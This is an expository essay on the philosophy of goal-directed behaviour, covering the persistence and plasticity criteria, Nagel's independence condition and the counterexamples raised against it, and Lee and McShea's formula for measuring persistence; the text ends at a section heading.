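# Persistence and plasticity: analysing and measuring goal-directed behaviour

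## Two signs of goal-seeking behaviour

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends to bring about or maintain some end state. A falcon chasing its prey is an example, and most people would agree that a heat-seeking missile and a human body keeping its temperature near 37 °C are too. These systems differ in material, origin and whether anything in them thinks, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about which shared feature makes the word "goal" fit all of them.

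Much of that argument depends on two signs. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the goal from different starting points and, in the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's version, by different routes. Nagel put both signs at the centre of his account of goal-directedness. Decades later, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, the Duke University biologists Lee and McShea (2020) gave a formula for measuring each sign and applied both to swimming bacteria and to a person following a heat gradient.

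### A torpedo, a bacterium and a marble

A homing torpedo steers toward the noise of a ship. In an example from Lee and McShea, the sound of a passing pod of whales may draw the torpedo off course, but it shows persistence by turning back toward the ship once the whales have gone. The torpedo would also have found a course to the ship if it had been launched from the south or west, and this ability to reach the ship from different starting points is plasticity.

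A bacterium in a petri dish with sugar at the centre behaves in much the same way. Small random currents in the fluid keep knocking it off its path, and it keeps correcting its course. It reaches the sugar whether it starts at the edge of the dish or near the middle. Nobody designed the bacterium and it has no brain, so a system can show both signs without a designer or thought.

A marble released near the rim of a round bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the lowest point. A flick on the way down changes its path but not where it stops. It stops at the same place when released from any point on the rim or partway down, whether it rolls straight or, after a sideways push, in a long spiral. By the definitions above, the marble is both persistent and plastic, and its plasticity includes taking different routes. Yet few people would say that a marble rolling downhill has a goal.

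The marble is one of many equilibrium systems, which are systems that settle into a steady state. Garson (2008), in *Function and Teleology*, gives as further examples a pendulum that swings to rest and an elastic solid that springs back after a pull. He adds that almost any system can be described as seeking an equilibrium, which it can reach from different initial states and in different ways. If so, the two signs alone exclude almost no systems. The equilibrium problem is how to exclude such systems without also excluding the torpedo and the bacterium.

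In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) requires a persistent system to make compensatory changes when something disturbs it, whereas Lee and McShea require only that the entity return to its trajectory. A defender of the two signs might therefore say that the marble compensates for nothing and the bowl merely pushes it about. But they would need to define "compensatory change", because the force on the marble does change as it moves up the side, in the direction that brings the marble back.

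One could also accept that the marble is goal-directed. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby points out that it recovers only within a narrow range of circumstances (it will not travel back into the bowl if taken out), so one might call it goal-directed to a lesser degree than a missile. He also warns that such counterexamples rest on intuitions about what falls under a concept, which makes firm conclusions hard to draw. The warning is fair, but the intuition that the marble is not goal-directed is about as firm as any in this debate, and most of the philosophers who built on the two signs have tried to respect it.

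### Accounts without minds or causes in the future

The obvious way to exclude the marble is to define a goal as something an agent wants. Okasha (2022), reviewing Nagel's arguments in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, brings out one clear merit of this view, which is that an intention exists before the action it leads to, so the cause comes before the effect. But the view is too narrow, because it fits a student walking to a lecture but not a bacterium, a kidney, or a tadpole developing into a frog. Nagel thought there was no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire.

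One could explain the torpedo's goal-directedness by the intentions of the engineer who built it. Tugby objects that an intention is already directed at an end, so this would explain one goal-like thing by another and leave the general question unanswered. A machine's behaviour can also differ from what its designer intended. In 1950, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility that a weapon's organisation might direct it at innocent people, against its maker's wishes.

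Explaining goal-directed behaviour without appealing to a mind raises a different puzzle. The statement that a salmon swims upstream in order to reach the stream where it hatched seems to explain the swimming by the arrival, which comes later. Read as an ordinary causal claim, the statement puts the cause after its effect. Tugby regards this worry as a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting without ever cutting anything, and then there is no future event to be the cause. The same is true of a torpedo that runs out of fuel halfway to a ship. Present facts about the torpedo and its surroundings must therefore make it true that the torpedo is heading for the ship.

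This removes the need for a cause in the future, but it does not identify the present fact that explains the behaviour. Biologists had reasons to want an answer in plain causal terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons why talk of purposes in biology remained suspect: it seemed to bring in a special life-force, to require causes in the future, to conflict with mechanistic explanation because of those two, and to attribute a mind where there is none. Persistence and plasticity seemed to avoid all four problems, because an observer can check for both with a stopwatch and a map, and neither definition, on the face of it, refers to wanting.

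### Three early accounts

The first influential attempt to analyse goal-directed behaviour came from wartime research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and a goal state. He and Bigelow developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which classifies all behaviour by a series of divisions and includes purpose among them.

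The most important division concerns negative feedback. A system works by negative feedback when its remaining error with respect to the goal controls what it does next in a way that reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. They excluded clocks, whose hands move in an orderly way but toward no final condition, and guns, which one can fire at random. They then used "teleology" (the traditional word for directedness toward ends) to mean only purpose controlled by feedback. On this usage nothing in the future acts on the present. The torpedo, for example, turns its rudder in response to signals it has already received from the target.

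They also described how the arrangement can go wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, overshoot further the other way, and swing in growing arcs until it misses the light. They compared this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Such a patient shows little disturbance at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. This is a problem for judging goal-directed behaviour by results alone, because the patient clearly has a goal but fails to reach it.

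Rosenblueth and colleagues did not discuss the marble, but before they turned to purpose they divided active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. The hand that lifts a marble to the rim supplies the energy for the roll down, so the marble seems to count as passive and to be excluded before the question of purpose arises. But the same rule would exclude a bird soaring toward its nest, since their own examples of passive behaviour were a thrown object and the soaring flight of a bird. Requiring feedback alone would not exclude the marble, unless feedback means more than a push that depends on the error, because in a round bowl the push toward the bottom grows with the marble's distance from it. Rosenblueth and Wiener may not have objected to including the marble. Tugby suspects that they would have accepted simple cases, since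 in 1950 they cited a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

The feedback account also excludes some behaviour that seems goal-directed. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew this but still counted the strike as purposeful, because they held that purpose requires a signal from the goal at some time, though not necessarily during the movement. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the harder case of people who search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, which can send no signal at all. The philosopher David Hull objected in 1973 that the body may get rid of excess water through the kidneys or, if they fail, through sweat, and that no single feedback system clearly governs both responses. Garson, who reports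 Hull's example, takes it to show that a system can have the plasticity that goal-directedness requires without negative feedback to guide it.

In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff emphasised the fit between behaviour and circumstances. On his account, a goal-directed system modifies its behaviour with respect to its target so as to attain the goal. The torpedo's rudder, for example, would have turned further to the left if the ship had been further to the left. Sommerhoff wanted one account that covered purposeful people, organisms that cannot form intentions, and machines. Okasha notes that Nagel shared this aim.

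In 1953, the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite identified plasticity as the distinguishing mark of goal-directed behaviour: the system attains the goal under a variety of circumstances. Tugby, following Garson, explains that these circumstances include different environments as well as different starting points. A falcon that can catch prey in both still air and a gale is therefore more plastic than one that can do so only in still air. Braithwaite accordingly treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The marble does less well on this wider test but doesn't fail outright, because it will still reach the lowest point if the bowl is tilted slightly or half filled with oil.

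### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose two sealed boxes on wheels both follow a lamp around a room, whichever corner they start from, and recover from every shove. A behavioural account of goal-directedness must classify them the same way, because it is based only on what a system does in relation to its surroundings. A mechanistic account may distinguish them once the boxes are opened, because it is based on how the parts inside produce the behaviour.

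Lee and McShea place Sommerhoff and Braithwaite in the behavioural tradition, and the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in the mechanistic one, because negative feedback is an internal mechanism. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called their own method "behavioristic" and explained that it leaves out the structure of the object and studies only the relation between input and output. Tugby accordingly groups them with Braithwaite. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, an early reply, had already called their view mechanistic. Both labels are partly justified. Without opening a machine, an experimenter can find out whether it uses feedback by covering the lamp and watching whether the course changes. But the experimenter is then learning how the behaviour comes about, and two machines could trace the same path even if only one relied on signals from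 the lamp.

A practical advantage of the behavioural approach is that an observer can discover a system's goal without knowing anything about its parts, by moving it, blocking it and watching where it goes. Its weakness is that its definitions also count the marble as goal-directed. This led several writers to add requirements about the system's internal workings. Nagel added a condition on how the variables that govern a system relate to one another, an idea with roots in Sommerhoff's work. Mayr required an internal program, and called processes such as the marble's, which reach an end through natural laws alone, "teleomatic". The two traditions are therefore more like stages of one argument than rival schools, and some authors belong to both.

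Two questions underlie the disagreement and are easy to confuse: how an observer can tell that a system has a goal, and what having a goal consists in. Okasha faults Nagel for confusing them. Nagel had objected to Mayr that people reliably judge an organism's goals even though nobody can see the program inside it. Okasha replies that this may be true, but the program may still be what makes those judgements correct. Similarly, persistence and plasticity in general could be excellent evidence of goal-directedness without being all there is to it.

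### State space, and two misleading words

The torpedo, the bacterium and the marble all move through ordinary space, but many goals are not places. A thermostat that controls heating and cooling, for example, keeps a house at a set temperature, say 20 °C. To describe starting points and courses in such a case, we need the idea of a state space, which is the set of all states a system can be in, treated as a space through which the system moves. If only the temperature of the house matters, its state space is a line and the goal is the point at 20 °C. If humidity matters too, the state space is a plane. The house may start at 12 °C on a cold morning or 27 °C on a summer afternoon, and it reaches 20 °C from either starting point, which is plasticity. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 18 °C, it then climbs back to 20 °C, which is persistence.

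Lee and McShea extend the idea to a person who solves a problem in her head and so "moves" through a space that the problem defines. The metaphor fits less well here, because it is unclear how far a half-finished proof is from a finished one. The choice of space matters even for the marble. If the space includes only the marble's position, the marble repeatedly rolls past the bottom and away from the goal, but if it also includes speed, the marble's path winds inward to a single point, which represents the marble at rest at the bottom.

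Persistence and plasticity have other meanings in neighbouring fields. In research on random walks, persistence means a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Lee and McShea observe that a bacterium swimming in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent in that sense, but not at all persistent in the sense that matters for goals. Developmental biologists use plasticity to mean an organism's capacity to grow into different forms in different environments, whether or not those forms serve a common end. In physics, a plastic material keeps its new shape after the force is removed, whereas an elastic solid springs back and so counts as persistent in the sense used here.

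## Nagel's analysis and the condition he added

Ernest Nagel analysed goal-directedness in a chapter of *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in two lectures at Columbia University in March 1977, which he published as "Teleology Revisited". He wanted to explain what a goal-directed system is without using any word that already implies a purpose. By 1977 he called his account the system-property view, because it treats having a goal as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised.

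Biologists say that fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen, an example of Nagel's that Suppes (1980) repeats in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*. Nagel held that such a statement about the function of gills presupposes that the fish has a goal to which the gills contribute. If he could describe the goal in the ordinary language of causes, he could do the same for the function, and explanations in biology would have the same structure as explanations in physics. As Tugby explains Nagel's view, the only remaining difference would be that teleological explanations emphasise the end of a process, while mechanistic ones emphasise the conditions that started it.

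### His definitions of the two signs

Nagel described both signs more exactly. As Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Nagel required for plasticity that the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions. Persistence had to hold only within limits, but against threats from inside the system as well as from outside.

The first definition is easy to satisfy because it uses the word "or". A bead sliding down a straight wire counts as plastic because it can start from different heights, even though it has only one path to the bottom. A rat that always starts from the same corner of a maze also counts as plastic if it knows three ways to the food. The rat also shows how close persistence and plasticity are. If someone blocks its usual corridor and it takes another, it has adjusted to an obstacle, which is persistence, by using an alternative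 path, which is plasticity.

In the 1961 book Nagel gave a more formal version, which Tugby reconstructs. It concerns a system S in an environment, and a goal state G that is distinctive of S and not just a condition it happens to be in. Some parts of S causally affect whether it is in G, and the state of each part at a given moment is treated as the value of a variable. Nagel called a change in one of these variables a primary variation if it happens while S is in G and would take S out of G if all the others kept their values. S is "directively organised" toward G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S is still in G at some later time, or at least on its way back. Adding a variable for the environment extends the definition to disturbances from outside.

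This definition helps Nagel's case because it doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can apply to both a missile and a kidney. It also helps by allowing for degrees of directive organisation, since one system may compensate for a wider range of primary variations than another. A body that can cope with anything from a day without water to ten glasses in an hour is more directively organised than one that can cope only with small sips.

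### Water in the blood

Nagel's main biological example is the regulation of water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and the skin loses water as sweat. Along with drinking, these determine whether the amount of water goes up or down:

change in blood water = water drunk + water from muscles − water removed by kidneys − water lost as sweat

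To apply the definition with invented numbers, suppose that a person at rest drinks nothing, the muscles release 2 units of water an hour into the blood, the kidneys remove 1 and the skin loses 1. The total change is zero, so the blood stays in its goal state.

The person then starts drinking 3 units an hour. This is a disturbance from the environment, and if nothing else changed, the water content would keep rising. But the kidneys speed up to 3 units and the muscles slow down to 1, so the change is 3 + 1 − 3 − 1, which is zero again. On a hot day, the disturbance lowers the water content instead. If the skin loses 3 units and the person has nothing to drink, the kidneys can slow to half a unit while the muscles release 3.5.

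A primary variation can also begin inside the system. If the muscles start releasing 4 units instead of 2, the kidneys can compensate by removing 3 instead of 1. If the kidneys stop for an hour, the muscles can restore the balance by releasing 1 unit less, or the skin can restore it by losing 1 unit more. These two responses are alternative paths in Nagel's sense, since they lead from the same starting point to the same result. All four rates can vary while the water content stays near 90 per cent.

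### Why he wanted a third requirement

The marble in the bowl satisfies this definition too. Nagel conceded in 1977 that the two signs apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He concluded that a concept of goal-directedness based on them alone would distinguish nothing and be superfluous.

Bedau considers two ways of accepting this result and rejects both. The first is to grant that all equilibrium systems have goals. He objects that a defective system would then have the wrong goal. Suppose disease made a person's blood settle at 80 per cent water and return to 80 after every disturbance. By the two signs, 80 per cent would be the goal, but a doctor would say that the body was failing to reach 90. The objection also applies to Nagel's own view, because a requirement about independent variables would not change which state counts as the goal. Nagel's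 best reply is that the goal state must be distinctive of the system, provided that "the system" means the human body in general and not this patient's.

The second way is to say that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state where it settles. On this view, no goal-directed systems would exist without human beings, and forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have no goals. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough, since someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

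Nagel instead added the independence condition, which requires that, within certain limits, the value of each variable at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. He called such variables "orthogonal". In 1961 he had used the condition partly to avoid listing variables that could be worked out from others. In 1977 he also used it to exclude pendulums and marbles.

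A pendulum with a one-kilogram bob illustrates how the condition is meant to work. When the string is at 30 degrees to the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of 4.9 newtons. No other pull is possible at that angle, so the displacement determines the correcting force. In the body, by contrast, no law of nature determines how fast the kidneys must work when the muscles release 2 units an hour.

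Nagel's example of a machine that passes is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close a valve, so less steam enters the cylinders and the engine slows down. Nagel pointed out that when the governor isn't connected to the engine, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the ...", because no known law of nature relates the two. They vary together in the working engine only because someone joined them. Nagel added that if the relation between them were a law of nature, the engine with its governor would no longer count as goal-directed.

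Because the condition refers to known laws, whether a system meets it depends on the state of science. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes (2012), who had studied under Nagel, reports that Nagel did not mind this and considered it an honest admission. Nagel had been similarly frank in 1961, when he noted that people before Newton regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed both moved to reach their natural places. Later physics changed the classification. Nagel thought it was at least an open question whether the current division between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

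Oddly, this means that if physiologists discovered a law connecting the kidneys' rate with the muscles', the regulation of water would stop being goal-directed, though nothing in anyone's body would have changed. A defender could make the condition depend on all laws, known or unknown, but then nobody could be certain that any system satisfied it.

### Mayr's programme

Mayr also looked inside the system. On his account, as Okasha describes it, a goal-directed process has an endpoint where it stops and an evolved programme that guides it there. He was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA. A closed programme contains only inherited instructions, whereas experience can modify an open one, and Mayr thought that most complex animal behaviour depends on open programmes. He accepted that negative feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint, but thought it only made the process more precise.

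Mayr can exclude the marble because it has no programme. Nagel's most effective objection was that some processes have a programme but no goal. A tap below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick, and this response is clearly programmed. According to Suppes, Nagel held that the kick is not goal-directed because it lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex does nothing to overcome the obstruction. The example suggests that Mayr's account needs to require persistence, plasticity or both, as well as a programme.

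Nagel's other objections are weaker. He found the idea of an open programme obscure and difficult to apply. He also argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes such as the marble's while including the workings of a clock. This is a problem for Mayr's classification, but he could solve it by excluding the clock too, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already done. Nagel relied most on the objection that nobody can observe the programme. Suppes agreed with him in 1980, but Okasha's distinction between recognising a goal and having one seems to answer the objection.

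Suppes also noted that the two views are consistent. A tadpole's development might be plastic and persistent because of instructions in its DNA, in which case Mayr would be explaining the behaviour that Nagel describes. The choice between them matters most for cases like the governor, which is plastic and persistent but has no evolved programme. Nagel's account covers the governor, whereas Mayr's does so only if the arrangement of arms and valve counts as a kind of programme. Nagel's account is therefore more general, if the independence condition works.

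### Six versions of the condition

Nagel was unclear about which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tried six versions of the requirement. For each, he looked for a system that meets the requirement without having a goal, or one that has a goal but doesn't meet the requirement. He divided the forces on a system into deflecting forces, which move it away from the goal state, and restoring forces, which bring it back.

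The simplest version requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but Bedau offers two slightly more complicated pendulums as counterexamples. In the rubber pendulum, the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Nobody can work out the temperature from the strength of gravity, so two independent variables affect the swing. In the balloon pendulum, the whole pendulum hangs beneath a balloon, and the pull of gravity on the bob varies as the balloon rises and sinks with changes in air pressure. This is the weaker counterexample, because air pressure affects the swing mainly through gravity and one could argue that there is only one variable, but the rubber pendulum is enough to make the point. Air resistance and small changes in length affect all real pendulums, so most of them would also meet the requirement,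 and this version excludes only idealised systems.

An obvious response is that the temperature does nothing to bring the bob back. The second version therefore requires at least two independent restoring forces. The rubber and balloon pendulums don't meet this requirement because only gravity restores them, whereas the kidneys and muscles both restore the blood's water content. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. It meets the requirement, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob toward its lowest point, but adding a magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

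Nagel could object that these two forces are not independent in his sense. The bob's position determines how strongly both gravity and the magnet pull it back, so anyone who knows the first force can calculate the second. But this objection would also disqualify the blood, since its water content determines what both the kidneys and the muscles do in the working body. Bedau does not mention that the second version, by requiring two restoring forces, also seems to exclude Nagel's own example of the Watt governor, which corrects the engine's speed only by adjusting the supply of steam.

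The third version requires the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent. Gravity and the magnet do not work together, so the magnetic pendulum does not meet this requirement. But in Bedau's account of the blood, the kidneys and muscles don't work together either. Each responds only to the amount of water in the blood, just as gravity and the magnet each act on the bob whatever the other does. Bedau is right about the example as he describes it, but it is less certain that he is right about actual bodies, because he was simplifying Nagel's description, which itself simplified one by the physiologist Walter Cannon. Still, it would be hard to justify requiring an extra signal between the kidneys and muscles, since the regulation would seem just as goal-directed without one.

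Bedau's fourth version requires the deflecting and restoring forces to be independent of each other. This is close to Nagel's own reason for excluding the simple pendulum, and it also excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums. Bedau says this is because the two kinds of force balance in all these pendulums. Strictly, they balance only while something such as a steady wind holds the bob still, but he needs only the weaker claim that the bob's displacement determines the restoring force.

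The fourth version also excludes almost everything that does have a goal. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield made this objection in 1976, and it is decisive. A persistent system responds to a larger disturbance with a larger correction. If a torpedo's rudder were independent of the direction of the ship, for example, the torpedo would miss. So a system whose corrections are independent of disturbances can't be persistent, and Nagel required both.

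### The governor and the shattered bowl

Nagel accepted Woodfield's point and revised the condition. In Bedau's fifth version, the deflecting and restoring variables must be independent except for any balance the system itself brings about. This is why Nagel imagined the governor detached from the engine. While the two are connected, the engine's speed and the position of the governor's arms vary together, but only because of how the machine is built, and they stop doing so when it is taken apart.

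Bedau's wording adds that the system brings about this balance because of the variables' "role in goal-directed processes". Nagel cannot use that phrase to define goal-directedness without circularity, so the condition must rest only on the contrast between what the laws of nature require and what a particular structure produces.

Bedau replies that one can take a marble and bowl apart too. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, pushing the marble no longer produces a corresponding restoring force. The deflecting and restoring forces are then independent, so the marble in its bowl satisfies the condition just as the governor does.

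After someone disconnects the governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, and an experimenter can set each to any value while the other need not follow. After someone shatters the bowl, the marble still has a position, but there is no restoring force, because the slope of the wall produced it. Nagel asked for two variables that can take any combination of values, and the broken bowl leaves only one. So he could have ruled out the bowl, but kept the governor, by insisting that the parts survive the separation and keep their own range of states.

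This reply answers the example of the shattered bowl, but not that of a weight on a smooth table and a spring fixed to the wall. While they are apart, both parts remain intact and no law relates them, so any position of the weight is compatible with any length of the spring. Once someone hooks them together, the length of the spring depends on the position of the weight, and the weight returns to the same place after every push. The weight and spring match the dismantled governor in all these respects, yet they have no more of a goal than the marble does. Bedau's conclusion therefore stands, although his example does not fully support it.

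The spring does differ from the governor in that it pushes the weight directly, using energy it received from the disturbance, whereas the governor's arms control a separate supply of steam. But this difference is part of the theory that goal-directed systems work by negative feedback, not part of the independence condition. Tugby treats feedback and independence as complementary, because he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent in Nagel's sense. The reverse seems not to hold, since the spring's variables can be independent without a sensor or a separately controlled source of energy. If so, feedback distinguishes goal-directed systems from systems like the spring, which is what Nagel wanted his more abstract condition to do.

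### Complexity and the compound pendulum

The sixth version, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, drops the independence requirement. It requires instead that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. The marble fails because its displacement directly causes a push from the wall. A guided missile and a woodpecker searching for grubs both pass.

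In response, Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, which hangs from a balloon above an electromagnet. He suspends it from the bob of a second pendulum and puts everything in a chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature in the chamber, which changes the length of the rubber band. The causes are now complicated and remote, but the pendulum still has no goal.

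The machine is a weaker objection to Van Gulick's requirement than it looks, because he could say that the compound pendulum fails the requirement for the same reason as a simple one. The requirement concerned the path from the bob's displacement to the force that corrects it, and on that path the magnet still pulls the steel bob directly. The waterfall affects the magnet's strength and the traffic affects the rubber band's length, but neither lies on that path.

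To answer him, Bedau would have to make the path itself longer. Suppose the displacement of the bob operated a switch, the switch opened a gate at the waterfall, and the extra current pulled the bob back. The connection would then be indirect, but the system would work something like a thermostat, and many people would be willing to say that it has a goal. A better counterexample would be a weight joined to a long series of springs, levers and pulleys, so that each push travels down the whole series and back. This connection is indirect and can be made as complicated as one likes, but there is no more reason to attribute a goal to this system than to a weight on a single spring. So an indirect connection is not sufficient for having a goal, though the switch example suggests that some kinds of indirect connection may matter.

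Bedau thinks that no amount of added complexity will turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system, because the difference is one of kind, and he proposes that it lies in whether the behaviour is of value to anything. His examples only partly support the first claim. Each shows that one particular addition makes no difference, but a series of additions still might. Nagel held that directive organisation comes in degrees, so he would not have expected a single magnet or rubber band to make the difference. The examples do establish that independence, in any of the senses Bedau tried, does not separate the systems Nagel wanted to include from those he wanted to leave out.

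### Goals that a system never reaches

Nagel added the independence condition to try to exclude systems that reach an end without having a goal. His account also has trouble with systems that have a goal but never reach it. Israel Scheffler, who had raised the case of people searching for the Holy Grail, also described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. Tugby explains that the cat has not reached its goal from several starting points or despite any obstacle, so it has shown neither plasticity nor persistence with respect to catching a mouse. If success is no longer required, the crouching fits many possible goals equally well, such as waiting for a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

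Nagel wanted to do without things like intentions, so he could not settle the matter by appealing to the cat's intention. His best reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out. He had already made the same kind of claim about the blood, when he wrote that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently if there had been more or less water in it.

Scheffler objected that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, yet it was not crouching there to get cream. Nagel could answer by applying his test to the crouching itself. If the mice had been using a hole on the other side of the room, the cat would have crouched there instead, but moving the cream from one cupboard to another would not have changed where the cat crouched. The crouching adjusts to where the mice are and not to where the cream is, which is a good reason to say that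 it is directed at mice. The test is less helpful for finer distinctions, and may not show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for any small animal living in that hole.

Another objection is that the system may have the goal even though the statement about what would have happened is false. Lowell Nissen imagined a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up after seeing how formidable the lock was. In a variant by Tugby, the owner of Scheffler's cat would offer it salmon the moment the mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Adding "provided that the goal does not change" does not repair the statement, because "goal" is the word to be defined. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" is no better if it only means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, because that is true of anything.

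Tugby points out that philosophers have faced the same problem in defining properties such as fragility, and that one of their solutions would help here. David Lewis suggested holding a thing's relevant inner properties fixed while asking what it would do. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if it stayed in its present physical and psychological state for long enough, which rules out the distraction of the salmon. But that state partly consists of desires, and a theory that avoids purposes cannot describe them as desires. The kidneys do not raise this problem, because one can describe the state in terms of tissue and chemistry.

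Douglas Ehring's 1984 example is harder to handle in this way. He described a bird of prey whose strikes are systematically off target, so that it usually wounds its prey without killing it. The bird wants to kill, but its behaviour reliably leads to wounding, and would do so in other circumstances too, so by the criteria of plasticity and persistence, wounding is its goal.

How serious this problem is depends on why the bird misses. Tugby suggests one version in which the prey in that region cast unusual shadows that confuse the bird. An observer who moved the bird to open ground would see it kill, so testing the system in a wider range of conditions solves the problem. If the fault is in the bird's own eyes or muscles, moving it won't help, but an observer could watch what it does after the first strike. It would turn and strike again if it wanted to kill, but stop if it wanted only to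 wound. The difficult case is a bird that always misses the kill and always flies away afterwards. Nagel could then appeal only to what is distinctive of birds of that species, as he could with the patient whose blood settles at 80 per cent. He would then have to give up the idea that an observer can discover a goal by studying the individual alone.

Some goals are ones that no one can reach. Chemists may search for an element that does not exist, and Tugby notes that they cannot be plastic with respect to finding it, because there are no routes to it. They may still be persistent in a loose sense, since they return to the search after every interruption. It also still makes sense to say that they would have found the element if it had existed. But mathematicians have proved that no one can construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. If someone tries, there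 is no possible situation in which she succeeds, so nothing useful follows from asking what she would have done in one.

Fred Adams and others proposed that a goal-directed system contains an inner representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. This would handle the examples of both the circle and the mousehole, because a person can represent what she cannot achieve. But critics doubt that a thermostat represents anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial, and a theory that covers machines needs more than that. Nagel could instead have allowed that people sometimes have goals because of their intentions, while kidneys and governors have them because of their organisation. He would then have had to give up the single account of people, organisms and machines that he and Sommerhoff both wanted.

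## Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity

Philosophers proposed and rejected conditions like Nagel's for decades without agreeing on a definition. Lee and McShea postponed the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. They took systems that almost everyone already counts as goal-directed, such as a bacterium swimming toward food, and measured how persistent and plastic each one is. They hoped that knowing how the two signs vary between species and under different circumstances would help philosophers say what goal-directedness is.

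This approach relies on agreement about which processes are goal-directed. As Okasha observes, Mayr and Nagel also assumed they knew which processes these were, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their analyses against those examples. Lee and McShea instead measure the agreed cases, so a disputed case such as the marble can't refute them as it refuted a definition, but their measurements can't settle whether the marble is goal-directed either.

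Lee and McShea wanted to support two claims about the concept of goal-directedness. The first is that it comes in degrees. For example, a person driving home after a long day may be less directed at getting there than the same person on a fresh morning. This claim is less new than they suggest, because Braithwaite and Nagel had both allowed for degrees, but Lee and McShea add a way to put numbers on them.

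Their second claim is that goal-directedness has at least two components, persistence and plasticity, which are partly independent. Nagel required both as signs of goal-directedness but treated it as a single property. Lee and McShea compare goal-directedness with intelligence, which some psychologists divide into several abilities, and suggest that it may have further components, such as how steady an entity's persistence is over time. If they are right, there may be no single answer to which of two animals is more goal-directed, since one could be more persistent and the other more plastic.

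### Counting good moves

To measure persistence, an observer divides a path into moves and counts the good moves, those that reduce the distance to the goal. The simplest measure is G/N, where G is the number of good moves and N is the number of all moves. But if an entity moves at random on an open line, about half its moves will be good, so G/N will be about 0.5 even though the entity has no tendency to approach the goal.

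Lee and McShea therefore subtract the share that chance alone would produce. They use R for the probability that a randomly moving entity at a given place makes a good move, and define persistence as:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

The numerator is how much better than chance the entity does, and the denominator is the largest improvement on chance that is possible there. P is therefore 1 if every move is good and 0 if the entity does no better than a random entity.

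The same formula follows from a simple model. Suppose an entity heads for the goal on a fraction P of its moves and moves at random on the rest. Its directed moves are always good and its random moves are good with probability R, so:

G/N = P + (1 − P) × R

Solving this for P gives Lee and McShea's formula. A P of 0.3 therefore means that the entity does as well as one that heads for the goal on 30 per cent of its moves and wanders on the other 70 per cent. The entity need not move this way, because a slight bias towards the goal on every move would give the same result.

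On an open line R is 0.5, and the formula becomes simpler:

P = (G/N − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2G/N − 1

An entity that makes 75 good moves out of 100 has a P of 0.5. One that makes 45 has a P of −0.1, which Lee and McShea would treat as zero, because something attracted to a goal should do worse than chance only by accident.

Every good move counts equally, however much it shortens the distance. Lee and McShea suggest that a later version could give more weight to moves that point more directly at the goal. P also depends on what the observer counts as one move. Suppose an insect on a line takes 60 per cent of its steps toward the goal, each independent of the others, so that P is 0.2. If a camera records its position only after every third step, about 65 per cent of the recorded moves will be good, because two good steps outweigh one bad one. P then rises to about 0.3, although the insect's behaviour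 hasn't changed. Two values of P are therefore comparable only if the observers divided the paths in a similar way.

### Boundaries on a 6×6 grid

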